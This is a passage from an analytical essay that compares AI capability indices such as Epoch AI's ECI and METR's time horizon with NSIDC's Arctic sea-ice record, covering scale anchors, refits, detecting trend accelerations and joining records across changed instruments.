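Percentages of an ECI score are therefore meaningless. Sea-ice extent can be 28 percent below average because zero square kilometres means no ice. Zero on the ECI is 130 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI could have put it anywhere. A score of 165 is 10 percent higher than 150, but after the doubling and subtraction above, the same two models would score 80 and 50, a difference of 60 percent. Differences between scores can still be compared with each other. If two models are 10 and 20 points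 ahead of a third, the second lead is twice the first on every version of the scale.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This relies on the assumption, built into the σ function, that an improvement from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as one from 73 to 88, or from 88 to 95. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The order of the models and the general direction of the trend would probably stay the same, but small differences between the sizes of jumps could change.

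### Changing the anchors and refitting the model

If Epoch AI moved its anchors to 100 and 200, every score would change, but a reader could convert them back with one line of arithmetic. This would be like NSIDC's change in 2013. A refit is more serious because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. New results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and through it the scores of other models that took the benchmark years earlier. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

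The anchors can hide part of this movement. Suppose the raw estimates, before Epoch AI converts them, are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.0 for GPT-5 and 4.6 for a newer model. The two anchors are fixed at 130 and 150, so the 2.0 raw units between them equal 20 points, and the newer model gets 130 + 20 × 3.6/2.0, or 166. Then new data lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.8. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model rises to 130 + 20 × 3.6/1.8, or 170, even though it has answered no more questions.

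For the same reason, the two anchors have no error bars. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A mistake about the gap between the anchors matters more the further a model is from them, and the frontier moves away from both every few months.

Epoch AI made a larger change in November 2026. It had previously looked for the single set of values that best fitted the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a method that produces a range of plausible values for each model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, Tim H (2026) described a side effect in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9 percent, and near 100 percent tiny differences in score correspond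 to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9 percent requires a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99 percent requires about 44. The actual effect should be much smaller than 11 points, because the model's other scores limit how far its estimate can move. Changing the reference period for sea ice has no such effect, because it can't alter any past extent.

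Refits also make it risky to compare scores published in different months. Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry* puts GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index in September 2026, with 166. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had published the new method between those two dates, on November 4, so part of the eight-point difference could come from the method. The correct comparison would use both models' scores from the same fit. NSIDC's readers don't have this problem with the 2013 change, because an extent from 2012 was the same number before and after it.

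Although its indicator needs refitting, Epoch AI could still follow NSIDC's example by keeping each month's complete set of scores available and publishing the old and new values together whenever the method changes. Readers could then separate the models' progress from revisions to the index.

### One index or several

Anyone who uses a single scale also assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

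Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software, so the general ranking would have misled a customer choosing between them for programming. The cybersecurity index needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index has almost none on that subject.

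Each of these indexes puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the software and mathematics indexes would both rise 20 points between those models even if AI had improved twice as much at software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore warns that readers can't use the indexes to compare long-term progress between fields, although they can show a sudden jump, or one company's models catching up in a field where they had lagged. Similarly, if NSIDC rescaled its ice figures so that every Arctic sea showed the same loss between 1985 and 2005, readers could still see which seas had an unusual year, but not which were melting fastest.

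Ho and colleagues suggest estimating several skills at once as future work. This would avoid putting everything on one scale, but it would make the scales harder to choose. With one skill, a researcher has two free choices, how far to shift the scale and how much to stretch it. With two skills there are six, because the researcher can also mix the skills in different proportions without changing the predictions, and with four there are 20. Each choice needs a convention or an extra assumption, and the resulting numbers would be harder to explain to the public than the present index.

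### A baseline for something that doubles within months

The sea-ice average removes seasonal variation and evens out random differences between years. AI capability has no seasons, so an average for AI would only need to even out the random differences. NSIDC wants a period with little or no trend for that purpose, and AI has not had one. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

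An ordinary average over a fixed period makes a poor standard for AI because it depends too heavily on when the period ends. If a horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months, the first seven half-yearly readings are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes. Their average is about 18 minutes, and the last reading accounts for half of the total. Two years later the horizon is 1,024 minutes, or 56 times the average. If the reference period had started and ended one year later, the average would be 73 minutes, and the same model's horizon would be 14 times the average. NSIDC's reference period includes record lows, but the problem this causes is minor by comparison.

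The simplest replacement is a fixed reference model. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many people have used both. OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high setting, was about half a jump better than GPT-4. But a single reference model has the same problem as a single reference year for sea ice. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 of their original units a year, or about 0.52 jumps. If the jump is measured from GPT-4o, a slightly better model, it is smaller, and the same progress becomes 0.63 jumps a year. People's impressions of old models are also vague, as Ho and colleagues admit, and they will get vaguer as fewer readers remember using GPT-4. Reference models are useful for fixing a scale, but they don't show whether progress is normal.

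A fixed window of growth is closer to what NSIDC does. It compares the frontier's current rate of growth with its rate in a past period, rather than comparing a model's score with the average level of that period. The ratio of the two rates doesn't depend on the anchors, because stretching the ECI scale multiplies both by the same amount. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI already makes comparisons like this informally. It described Claude Fable 5.2's score as above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

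The choice of window still matters. The later pace is only 25 percent faster than the average rate over all their data, 0.55 units a year, because that average already includes some of the speed-up. NSIDC's argument against a sliding baseline is especially relevant to safety thresholds. Under one version of the threshold discussed earlier, a company would need stronger safeguards if progress ran at five times the trend for three months. If progress were normal for nine months and then five times faster for three, a trend based on the latest 12 months would have doubled, so the fast quarter would register as only 2.5 times the trend and the threshold would not be met. Anyone who writes such a rule should fix the reference window in advance.

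A logarithmic scale solves a different part of the problem by giving every doubling the same length on a chart, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. It also makes a reference average usable. In the example above, the middle of the first period on a logarithmic scale is 8 minutes, and 1,024 minutes is seven doublings higher. Moving the period a year later reduces this to five doublings, but the trend remains two doublings a year. With sea ice, a new reference period changed the percentage trend as well as the level.

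The ECI already works roughly like this. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. The ECI's steady climb and the time horizon's steep curve therefore largely show the same progress on two different scales, and showing only one of them can make AI progress look calm or frightening. But the conversion may not last. By that rule, Claude Fable 5.2, at 24 points above GPT-5, should have a horizon nearly 30 times as long, or more than 60 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in the same month. They used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that five points will always correspond to one doubling.

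Of the four options, human working time comes closest to square kilometres. It has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another, and it doesn't need an AI model as an anchor. Readers know what an hour is, and the unit will still make sense to readers who have never heard of GPT-5. METR can also plot hours on a logarithmic scale and compare the doubling rate with a fixed earlier window, so using hours doesn't rule out the better features of the other options.

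The main weakness of METR's scale is that someone has to keep timing people. If programmers come to rely on AI tools, METR will have to decide whether to time them with or without the tools, and switching from one to the other would change the unit. Longer tasks will also make the timings much more expensive. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of about 17 weeks in October 2028, with a range from less than three weeks to 30. A reader could easily understand that figure, but to check it METR would have to pay skilled people to spend months on each task.

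## Telling a trend from short-term variation

A reference average helps readers judge whether one September was unusual, but not whether the ice is still declining. To determine that, scientists have to separate the long-term change from the weather and from internal variability, the fluctuation that the climate system produces by itself. This is hard even with almost 48 years of data. In 2025 one group of researchers found that September ice had declined so slowly over 20 years that they couldn't distinguish the trend from zero, and in 2026 another group found that a similar pause in winter had ended. The upward trend in AI is obvious, and people argue instead about whether it has become steeper.

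### What averaging can and can't remove

NSIDC uses a five-day trailing average to determine each year's maximum and minimum extent, because storms can make the sensors register ice that isn't there and coastal conditions also disturb the readings. Five days is roughly how long a weather system takes to pass. When NSIDC adopted the method, it noted that the average lags slightly behind the daily figures. If the ice is growing by 100,000 square kilometres a day, the average is 200,000 square kilometres below the latest daily figure, because it reflects the extent two days earlier. During the melt season, the average is above the latest daily figure.

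Scientists use monthly averages for longer comparisons. Before Version 3 of the Sea Ice Index, NSIDC averaged the ice concentration in each cell over the month and calculated the extent from those averages. Users asked why the monthly figures didn't match the daily ones. A cell with 90 percent ice for ten days and open water for the other twenty has an average concentration of 30 percent, so the old method counted it in full. NSIDC now averages the daily extents, which in effect counts a third of the cell.

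Averaging greatly reduces errors that differ from day to day. If each daily figure has an independent error of 0.1 million square kilometres, a 30-day average has an error of 0.1/√30, or about 0.02 million. But if a warm spring has left 0.5 million square kilometres less ice than the long-term trend predicts, that shortfall is in all 30 daily figures and in their average. According to an NSIDC guide to sea-ice trends, such year-to-year variation is large. The guide cites research that attributes most of the variation in the Barents, Bering and Okhotsk seas to wind pushing the ice, and more of it in the Greenland and Labrador seas to ocean conditions. Only more years of data can average out these effects.

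### Twenty years without a significant September decline

*Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, a 2025 paper by England, Polvani and colleagues, reports a September sea-ice trend from 2005 to 2024 of −0.35 million square kilometres per decade in NSIDC's record and −0.29 million in OSISAF, a European satellite record. Neither trend was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, so random variation around a flat line could plausibly have produced either one. The steepest 20-year decline on record, from 1993 to 2012, was four to five times faster.

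The slowdown appeared in every month of the year, and in area as well as extent. Ice volume, estimated with a model that combines area and thickness, shrank from 2010 to 2024 at about a seventh of its long-term rate. The 15 percent threshold or some peculiarity of September is therefore unlikely to explain the pause.

England and colleagues used climate models to test whether such a pause is surprising. Modellers run the same model many times with the same greenhouse-gas emissions but slightly different starting conditions, so the runs differ only in their internal variability. In nearly 20 percent of the runs, September ice declined more slowly from 2005 to 2024 than it did in reality. The proportion ranged from zero to about 40 percent across models. Over 85 percent of the models had a faster average decline than the observed one, so natural fluctuations have probably offset some of the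 loss caused by human activity.

A minority view is that the human influence itself has temporarily weakened. One study found that adding smoke from recent forest fires to a climate model made the September ice recover quickly, but similar experiments with another model seemed to give the opposite result. About half the models England and colleagues examined show a modest slowdown in the human-caused decline and about half show a modest speed-up, so they don't establish whether the human influence has weakened.

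Among the runs that contained a pause, the pause lasted another five years in nearly one in two and another ten in one in four. These odds are rough, differing by about 25 percentage points either way between models. The researchers also had to leave out models that produced fewer than five pauses, which may make pauses look more persistent than they are. After a pause, the runs tended to lose ice about 0.6 million square kilometres per decade faster than the long-term rate, so a long pause is poor evidence that the ice is safe.

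### Two winters that changed the result

The winter trend had also weakened until the lows of 2025 and 2026. In *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) averaged the extent over November to January, when the ice is growing, and over February and March, when it peaks. Between 2024 and 2025, the November to January average fell by 0.72 million square kilometres and the February to March average by 0.93 million, the largest one-year drops in the satellite record for those periods. In 2026, the November to January average fell again, while the February to March average recovered by 0.30 million but was still the second lowest on record.

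Chan and colleagues then recalculated the trend for successive 20-year windows. The decline weakened steadily in windows ending from 2016 to 2024. It was statistically significant again in both parts of the winter for the window ending in 2026, even after they allowed for similarity between consecutive years.

Two low years can change a 20-year trend if they fall at the end of the window. In a straight-line fit, each year's influence is proportional to its distance from the middle of the window, so the final year counts 19 times as much as either of the two middle years. If the last two years are each 0.8 million square kilometres lower than they would otherwise have been, the fitted trend becomes steeper by about 0.22 million square kilometres per decade. If those two low years fell in the middle instead, the trend would be almost unchanged.

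Low years at the start of a window have the opposite effect. England and colleagues' window began with 2005, a record low at the time, and included the still lower 2007 soon afterwards. The steepest window, 1993 to 2012, ended on a record low. The choice of dates affects the trend even if nobody chose them unfairly. Any one year has less effect in a longer window, and Chan and colleagues found that the 30-year winter trend was downward throughout.

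The trend also depends on the season. The September minimums of 2025 and 2026 both tied for tenth lowest, so they are not a comparable sign that the summer pause has ended. At the end of 2026, someone could therefore cite a published trend to support the claim either that Arctic ice is declining significantly or that it has barely declined for two decades. But both groups of researchers think that internal variability temporarily offset a continuing decline. In the model runs that Chan and colleagues considered most like the real events, the probability that the 20-year trend for February and March would stay significant was above 75 percent through 2030.

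### How long a record has to be

The formula for the uncertainty of a trend shows why decades are necessary. Suppose that the ice follows a straight line, with random departures from it that have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the fitted slope is σ divided by the square root of the sum of each year's squared distance from the middle of the record. For n consecutive years that sum is (n³ − n)/12, which gives

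standard error = σ√(12/(n³ − n))

Because of the n³, doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the trend to roughly a third. The longer record has more points, and they are spread over more time.

This example assumes a σ of 0.5 million square kilometres and a true loss of 0.08 million a year. A slope is usually called significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. If successive years are correlated, each one adds less new information, so the standard error must be multiplied by √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. For r = 0.3, the factor is 1.36.

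| Years of data | Standard error (million sq km a year) | Slope ÷ error, independent years | Slope ÷ error, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.030 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 0.011 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

Ten years are too few to detect this decline, even if the years are independent. Fifteen are enough if they are independent, but borderline if they are correlated. When the expected ratio is 2, as in the borderline case, chance will push the measured ratio below 2 about half the time. Having a good chance of detecting the decline would take closer to 20 years.

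But the Arctic has just gone 20 years without a significant September trend. Based on the figures in the table, a trend as weak as −0.29 million square kilometres per decade has a less than 1 percent chance of appearing when the true rate is −0.8 million, or about 3 percent if neighbouring years are correlated. In England and colleagues' climate models, the chance is nearly 20 percent. The gap exists partly because the true rate differs between models. The rest probably comes from slow ocean changes that can last a decade or more, which a correlation between neighbouring years doesn't capture. The formula therefore gives only a minimum for how long the record must be.

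It also shows that a statistically insignificant trend doesn't rule out a substantial decline. If years are independent and σ is 0.5, the 95 percent range around NSIDC's trend of −0.35 million per decade runs from a loss of 0.76 million to a gain of 0.06 million. That range includes zero, but it also comes close to the long-term rate of loss. A public indicator that reported only "no significant decline" would probably leave many readers believing there had been no decline.

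### The same calculation for AI

Growth in METR's time horizon is naturally measured in doublings. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon grows by 1.7 doublings a year. The error can be estimated from METR's confidence intervals. In Epoch AI's compiled data, GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes, with an interval from 67 to 271. Those bounds are each about one doubling away from the estimate, which suggests a standard error of about half a doubling.

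One year's growth is therefore more than three times the error in a single measurement. For sea ice, one year's loss is about a sixth of the typical random departure from the trend. If companies release a new frontier model every two months, the formula shows a significant upward trend after six releases, which cover ten months. For the sea ice in the table, it would take 13 years to show a significant decline.

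Detecting a change of pace takes longer. Between one release and the next, a seven-month doubling time adds 0.29 doublings and a four-month doubling time adds 0.50, so an analyst has to detect a difference of 0.21 doublings per release. That takes seven releases, or a year, if the old rate is known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate the old rate too, it takes about nine releases on each side of the change. With an error of a whole doubling per model, it would take 11 releases even if the old rate were known. An error that large is plausible, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, runs from under two hours to more than 20.

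More frequent releases only slightly shorten the time needed to detect a trend. With a new model every month, the analyst would need 11 models, which cover ten months instead of twelve. Most of the information comes from the passage of time, as it does with sea ice.

All of this assumes that the models' errors are independent, but METR tests every model on largely the same tasks, so testing more models can't average out an error in the human completion times. If that error is uniform, it doesn't affect the trend. It also cancels out when models are compared, which makes those comparisons more reliable than the models' separate intervals suggest.

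An error that grows with task length affects the trend. Suppose the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 28 months, which is four doublings at seven months each. If the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 hours, which looks like five doublings at 5.6 months each. Testing another 20 models on the same tasks would give the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval. Only new tasks or better human timings could expose the mistake. Finding the same speed-up on a separate set of benchmarks is therefore better evidence than adding more models to the same chart.

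### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record when they appeared, and fitted two straight lines to their scores, choosing the date where the lines met to give the best fit. In that fit, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. The 90 percent interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The pace probably changed, but 17 models are too few to show exactly when or by how much. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a sudden bend.

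Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability, by fitting each curve to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the later data. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description of these three was two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a much flatter one for all other models. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test couldn't establish the rate of growth. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. It also gives a model just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training.

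In most of these tests, Epoch AI used a series of the best scores so far, which can never fall. Measurement errors therefore don't cancel out, because the series leaves out the unlucky scores. Suppose ten equally capable models come out in a row, each measured with an independent error of half a doubling. On average, the best of them will appear to have a horizon about 70 percent longer than the true one, although there has been no progress. More frequent releases also give the series more chances to rise, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a sloping line between records instead of a flat step, and by using only the main numbered releases of the largest companies. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

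If NSIDC published only the lowest September extent so far, the chart would have dropped in 2007 and 2012 and been flat ever since. Readers would not see the 14 years of consistently low ice that followed, or the natural variation they need to judge the next record. A chart of AI progress should at least show other models alongside the record-setting ones.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon an acceleration in AI progress could be detected. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly doubled in pace, then used a program to look for a bend in the trend. With realistic noise and all models speeding up together, the program detected the change within two to three months. But in data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38 percent of cases on average, and in up to 54 percent under the worst conditions.

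These detection times are much shorter than the one year calculated above, probably because the program reported an acceleration whenever the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first, without requiring the difference to be statistically significant. This would also help explain the false alarms. If a real acceleration were under way in one out of every ten tests and the program never missed it, a false alarm rate of 38 percent would mean that fewer than one alarm in four was genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On the real data, the 2024 speed-up was 1.95 times, just below their twofold threshold, so a rule that relied on the threshold alone would have missed the clearest change of pace in the record.

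### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a more recent acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

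METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative here because the 95 percent interval leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of models and dates.

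A sudden jump can look like a steeper slope. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, apart from a one-off gain of 10 points halfway through the latest year. A straight line fitted to that year alone has a slope of about 30 points a year, twice the underlying rate. A forecast that extended this line would be too high, because the jump would not recur.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, with no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less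 than METR's central estimate.

Another objection concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR's rough guess is that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI helping Anthropic's researchers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. But nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore just have been late to benefit from the same training methods.

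The ECI offers some support for this. In figures that run to the middle of 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, with no second bend. Continuing at that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 168 for November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 174, but it is one model, and Epoch AI had changed its method that month.

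A combined trend can also steepen even when none of its parts does. Todd gives revenue as an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total rose as Anthropic's share increased. Similarly, the AI frontier speeds up when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, even if neither has changed its pace. A public indicator could show this by publishing a separate trend for each company.

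Benchmark scores alone can't show what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Tracking progress for longer should help distinguish between possible causes. If Anthropic was catching up on training methods, its progress should settle at the new pace, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, each better model should make the next one arrive sooner and progress should keep accelerating.

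### What waiting costs

Sea-ice researchers have benefited from waiting to confirm a trend. After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, some scientists predicted an ice-free Arctic summer before 2020. England and colleagues call those predictions overly alarmist in hindsight, because the pause in ice loss followed. At 0.08 million square kilometres a year, the Arctic loses 1.2 million square kilometres of ice over the 15 years needed to confirm a trend, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the ice in place.

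Waiting for enough data to confirm a trend is a much bigger problem with AI than with sea ice. In the example above, an analyst needs a year to show that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. During that year the time horizon grows eightfold, compared with a little over threefold under the old trend. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, it would grow tenfold.

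Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research provides an example of such a delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned of this assessment almost four months after July 15, roughly the time in which the time horizon doubles at the recent rate.

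The sensible compromise is to publish both quick and slower results, as NSIDC does with its five-day and monthly averages. A quick test like Ho and colleagues' could prompt a closer look within a few months, but it raises too many false alarms to trigger safeguards automatically. Anyone declaring that the trend has changed should wait for more releases, and preferably for a second measure built from different tasks.

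The time needed to detect a change in pace also depends on the size of the change. At 15 ECI points a year, normal progress adds about 4 points in three months. Doubling the pace would add another 4, which is hard to distinguish from error when the 90 percent interval for a recent model extends about 3 points either way. Progress at five times the trend, the level in one proposed safety threshold, would add 15 points more than normal, so two well-measured models should be enough to detect it. The difference in detection time may be smaller in practice, since larger accelerations were only slightly quicker to detect in Ho and colleagues' simulations. Two models also aren't enough to tell whether the frontier has started to climb faster or has made a single jump, so a rule that must produce a result within three months would have to treat both the same way.

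## Keeping a series continuous when the instrument changes

The sea-ice record comes from six satellite sensors, and METR changed its set of tasks twice in 2026, but the trend calculations so far assume that one instrument produced the whole record. If a new instrument gives lower readings than the old one, the series drops on the day of the switch, and any line fitted across the join has the wrong slope. The usual remedy is intercalibration, in which researchers run both instruments on the same thing for a while, measure the difference between their readings, and adjust one to match the other.

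### Six sensors since 1978

The first sensor, SMMR, flew on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite and took readings every other day. The next two kinds, SSM/I and then SSMIS, flew on US Department of Defense weather satellites numbered F8, F11 and so on. The current sensor, AMSR2, is on a Japanese satellite.

| Sensor | Start of its part of the record | Overlap with the previous sensor |
|---|---|---|
| SMMR (Nimbus-7) | October 1978 | none |
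| SSM/I (F8) | August 1987 | about six weeks |
| SSM/I (F11) | December 1991 | about two weeks |
| SSM/I (F13) | 1995 | about five months |
| SSMIS (mainly F17) | January 2008 | about a year |
| AMSR2 (GCOM-W1) | January 2025 | three years, 2023 to 2025 |

The early overlaps were short, and the difference between two sensors' readings varies over the year. It is largest when the ice is melting, so a two-week overlap in December is a poor guide to the difference in an Arctic June.

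*Deriving long-term time series of sea ice cover from satellite passive-microwave multisensor data sets* (Cavalieri et al., 1999) describes how NASA joined the records from the first four sensors. The researchers adjusted the tie points, the reference readings for pure ice and pure water, until each new sensor gave nearly the same result as the old one. In the weeks when two sensors overlapped, the remaining differences were below 0.05 percent for extent and at most 0.6 percent for area. But the researchers had tuned the tie points on those same weeks, so the close match is weaker evidence of agreement during the rest of the year. They called the lack of a full year of overlap a major obstacle.

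### The switch to AMSR2

Gaps appeared in the SSMIS data starting in late April 2025. The instruments were well past their designed lifespan, and NSIDC also expected to lose access to their data. NSIDC's *New version release* announced Version 4 of the Sea Ice Index, which uses AMSR2 from January 1, 2025, and is identical to Version 3 before that date. NSIDC tried to make the new data fit the old record by adjusting AMSR2's readings and matching their spatial resolution to that of SSMIS.

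NSIDC's *User Notice*, published before the switch, warned that AMSR2 usually places the ice edge slightly further in than the older sensors do, which makes the extent smaller. The older sensors have a lower resolution, which blurs the edge. If a coarse sensor measures a wide patch of ocean that is 20 percent solid ice, the cell in the middle may be open water, but it is recorded as having 20 percent ice and the whole cell counts towards the extent. A sharper sensor records zero for the same cell. The AMSR2 figure may well be more accurate, but adding it to the older series still produces a false decline.

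Meier (2026), in *Assessment of sensor change on long-term NSIDC DAAC passive microwave sea ice*, measured the disagreement between the two sensors from 2023 to 2025. From January to March they give almost the same Arctic extent. In summer AMSR2 gives up to 100,000 to 150,000 square kilometres less, or 3 to 4 percent, largely because of surface melt. Earlier sensor changes followed the same seasonal pattern, with slightly smaller differences. NSIDC's preliminary SSMIS figures also differed from its final ones by a similar amount, so the daily Arctic figures already contained errors of this size.

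In the three-year comparison, Meier found differences in extent of up to 0.15 million square kilometres in the Arctic and 0.2 million in the Antarctic. Both exceed the maximums of about 0.1 million and 0.15 million that the notice had led users to expect. The switch affected sea-ice area more than extent. AMSR2 gives 0.1 to 0.2 million square kilometres less ice area in the Arctic throughout the year, and 0.3 to 0.4 million less in the Antarctic from November to January.

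NSIDC told users to expect a slightly more negative trend. If September extents from 2025 onward are 0.15 million square kilometres too low relative to earlier years, a straight line fitted to 1979 to 2026 shows an extra loss of about 750 square kilometres a year, less than 1 percent of the real loss of around 80,000. The error will grow as AMSR2 supplies more of the record, reaching about 2,500 square kilometres a year by 2036 if nobody corrects it.

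The same error affects shorter trends more. It would add about 0.04 million square kilometres per decade to a 20-year trend ending in 2026. That is more than a tenth of the weak September trend that England and colleagues found for 2005 to 2024, a period that ended just before the switch. Anyone who updates that calculation will have to allow for the new sensor before deciding whether the pause is over.

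The correction to AMSR2 figures has to vary with the season, because adding 0.15 million square kilometers to all of them would make the winter figures too high. A three-year overlap gives only three comparisons for each date, but AMSR2 has been in orbit since 2012, so a longer overlap is possible. NSIDC described its intercalibration as preliminary and planned to improve it.

The date of the join matters too. The sensors agree well in the Arctic on January 1, but their difference in the Antarctic peaks at 4 to 5 percent in late December and early January. The Antarctic series therefore probably contains a false drop between the last day of 2024 and the first day of 2025. A join in July would have avoided the visible drop, though the low summer readings would still have followed.

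### The disputed jump in the Antarctic record

NSIDC has published the size of the 2025 discontinuity, so researchers can allow for it. An earlier discontinuity in a different data set went unnoticed for years. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that Antarctic sea ice was expanding by about 0.06 million square kilometres per decade, a trend statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2013 it reported 0.13 to 0.20 million, although the record had grown by only a few years. Scientists began to look for physical explanations for the expansion.

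Eisenman, Meier and Norris (2014) found in *A spurious jump in the satellite record* that much of the increase came from data processing. The IPCC had used a data set made with the Bootstrap algorithm, whereas the Sea Ice Index uses a different method. When the data set's producers reprocessed it in 2007, they changed how they joined the records from two sensors at the December 1991 transition, the one with the two-week overlap. The difference between the old and new versions showed a step at that date, and nobody had documented its effect on the trend.

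A fairly small step in the record can account for much of a trend. If extents after 1991 were 0.2 million square kilometres too high compared with earlier ones, the slope of a line fitted to 1979 to 2012 would increase by about 0.08 million per decade, which is half of a trend of 0.16 million. The step would be hard to spot on a chart because it is only about 1 percent of the Antarctic winter maximum.

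Eisenman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reprocessing had introduced an error or removed one. Comiso and colleagues (2017), in *Positive Trend in the Antarctic Sea Ice Cover and Associated Changes in Surface Temperature*, reprocessed the data again to deal with the inconsistencies and still found an expansion, which suggests that the older version was wrong. Either way, scientists had been using a badly wrong trend from one of the two versions, and a simple comparison of the two in 2007 would have exposed the problem seven years sooner.

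The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme, has monitoring principles meant to prevent such failures. Its members should assess the effect of a new system before introducing it, run the old and new systems side by side for a suitable period, and document changes in instruments and processing as carefully as the data themselves. For satellites, the overlap should be long enough to establish the bias between the two systems. NSIDC did most of this in 2025. It warned users in advance and issued an analysis with Version 4, but Meier's three-year comparison was published in June 2026, more than ten months after the planned release date.

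### How to join two sets of tasks

With AI, the instrument is the set of tasks, and the models are what it measures. Nimbus-7 has stopped working, but AMSR2 can still measure the Arctic Ocean. METR has the opposite problem, because it can keep a set of tasks indefinitely but companies withdraw their old models. It can therefore arrange an overlap between old and new tasks at any time, as long as it still has access to models that are neither too weak for the new tasks nor too strong for the old ones.

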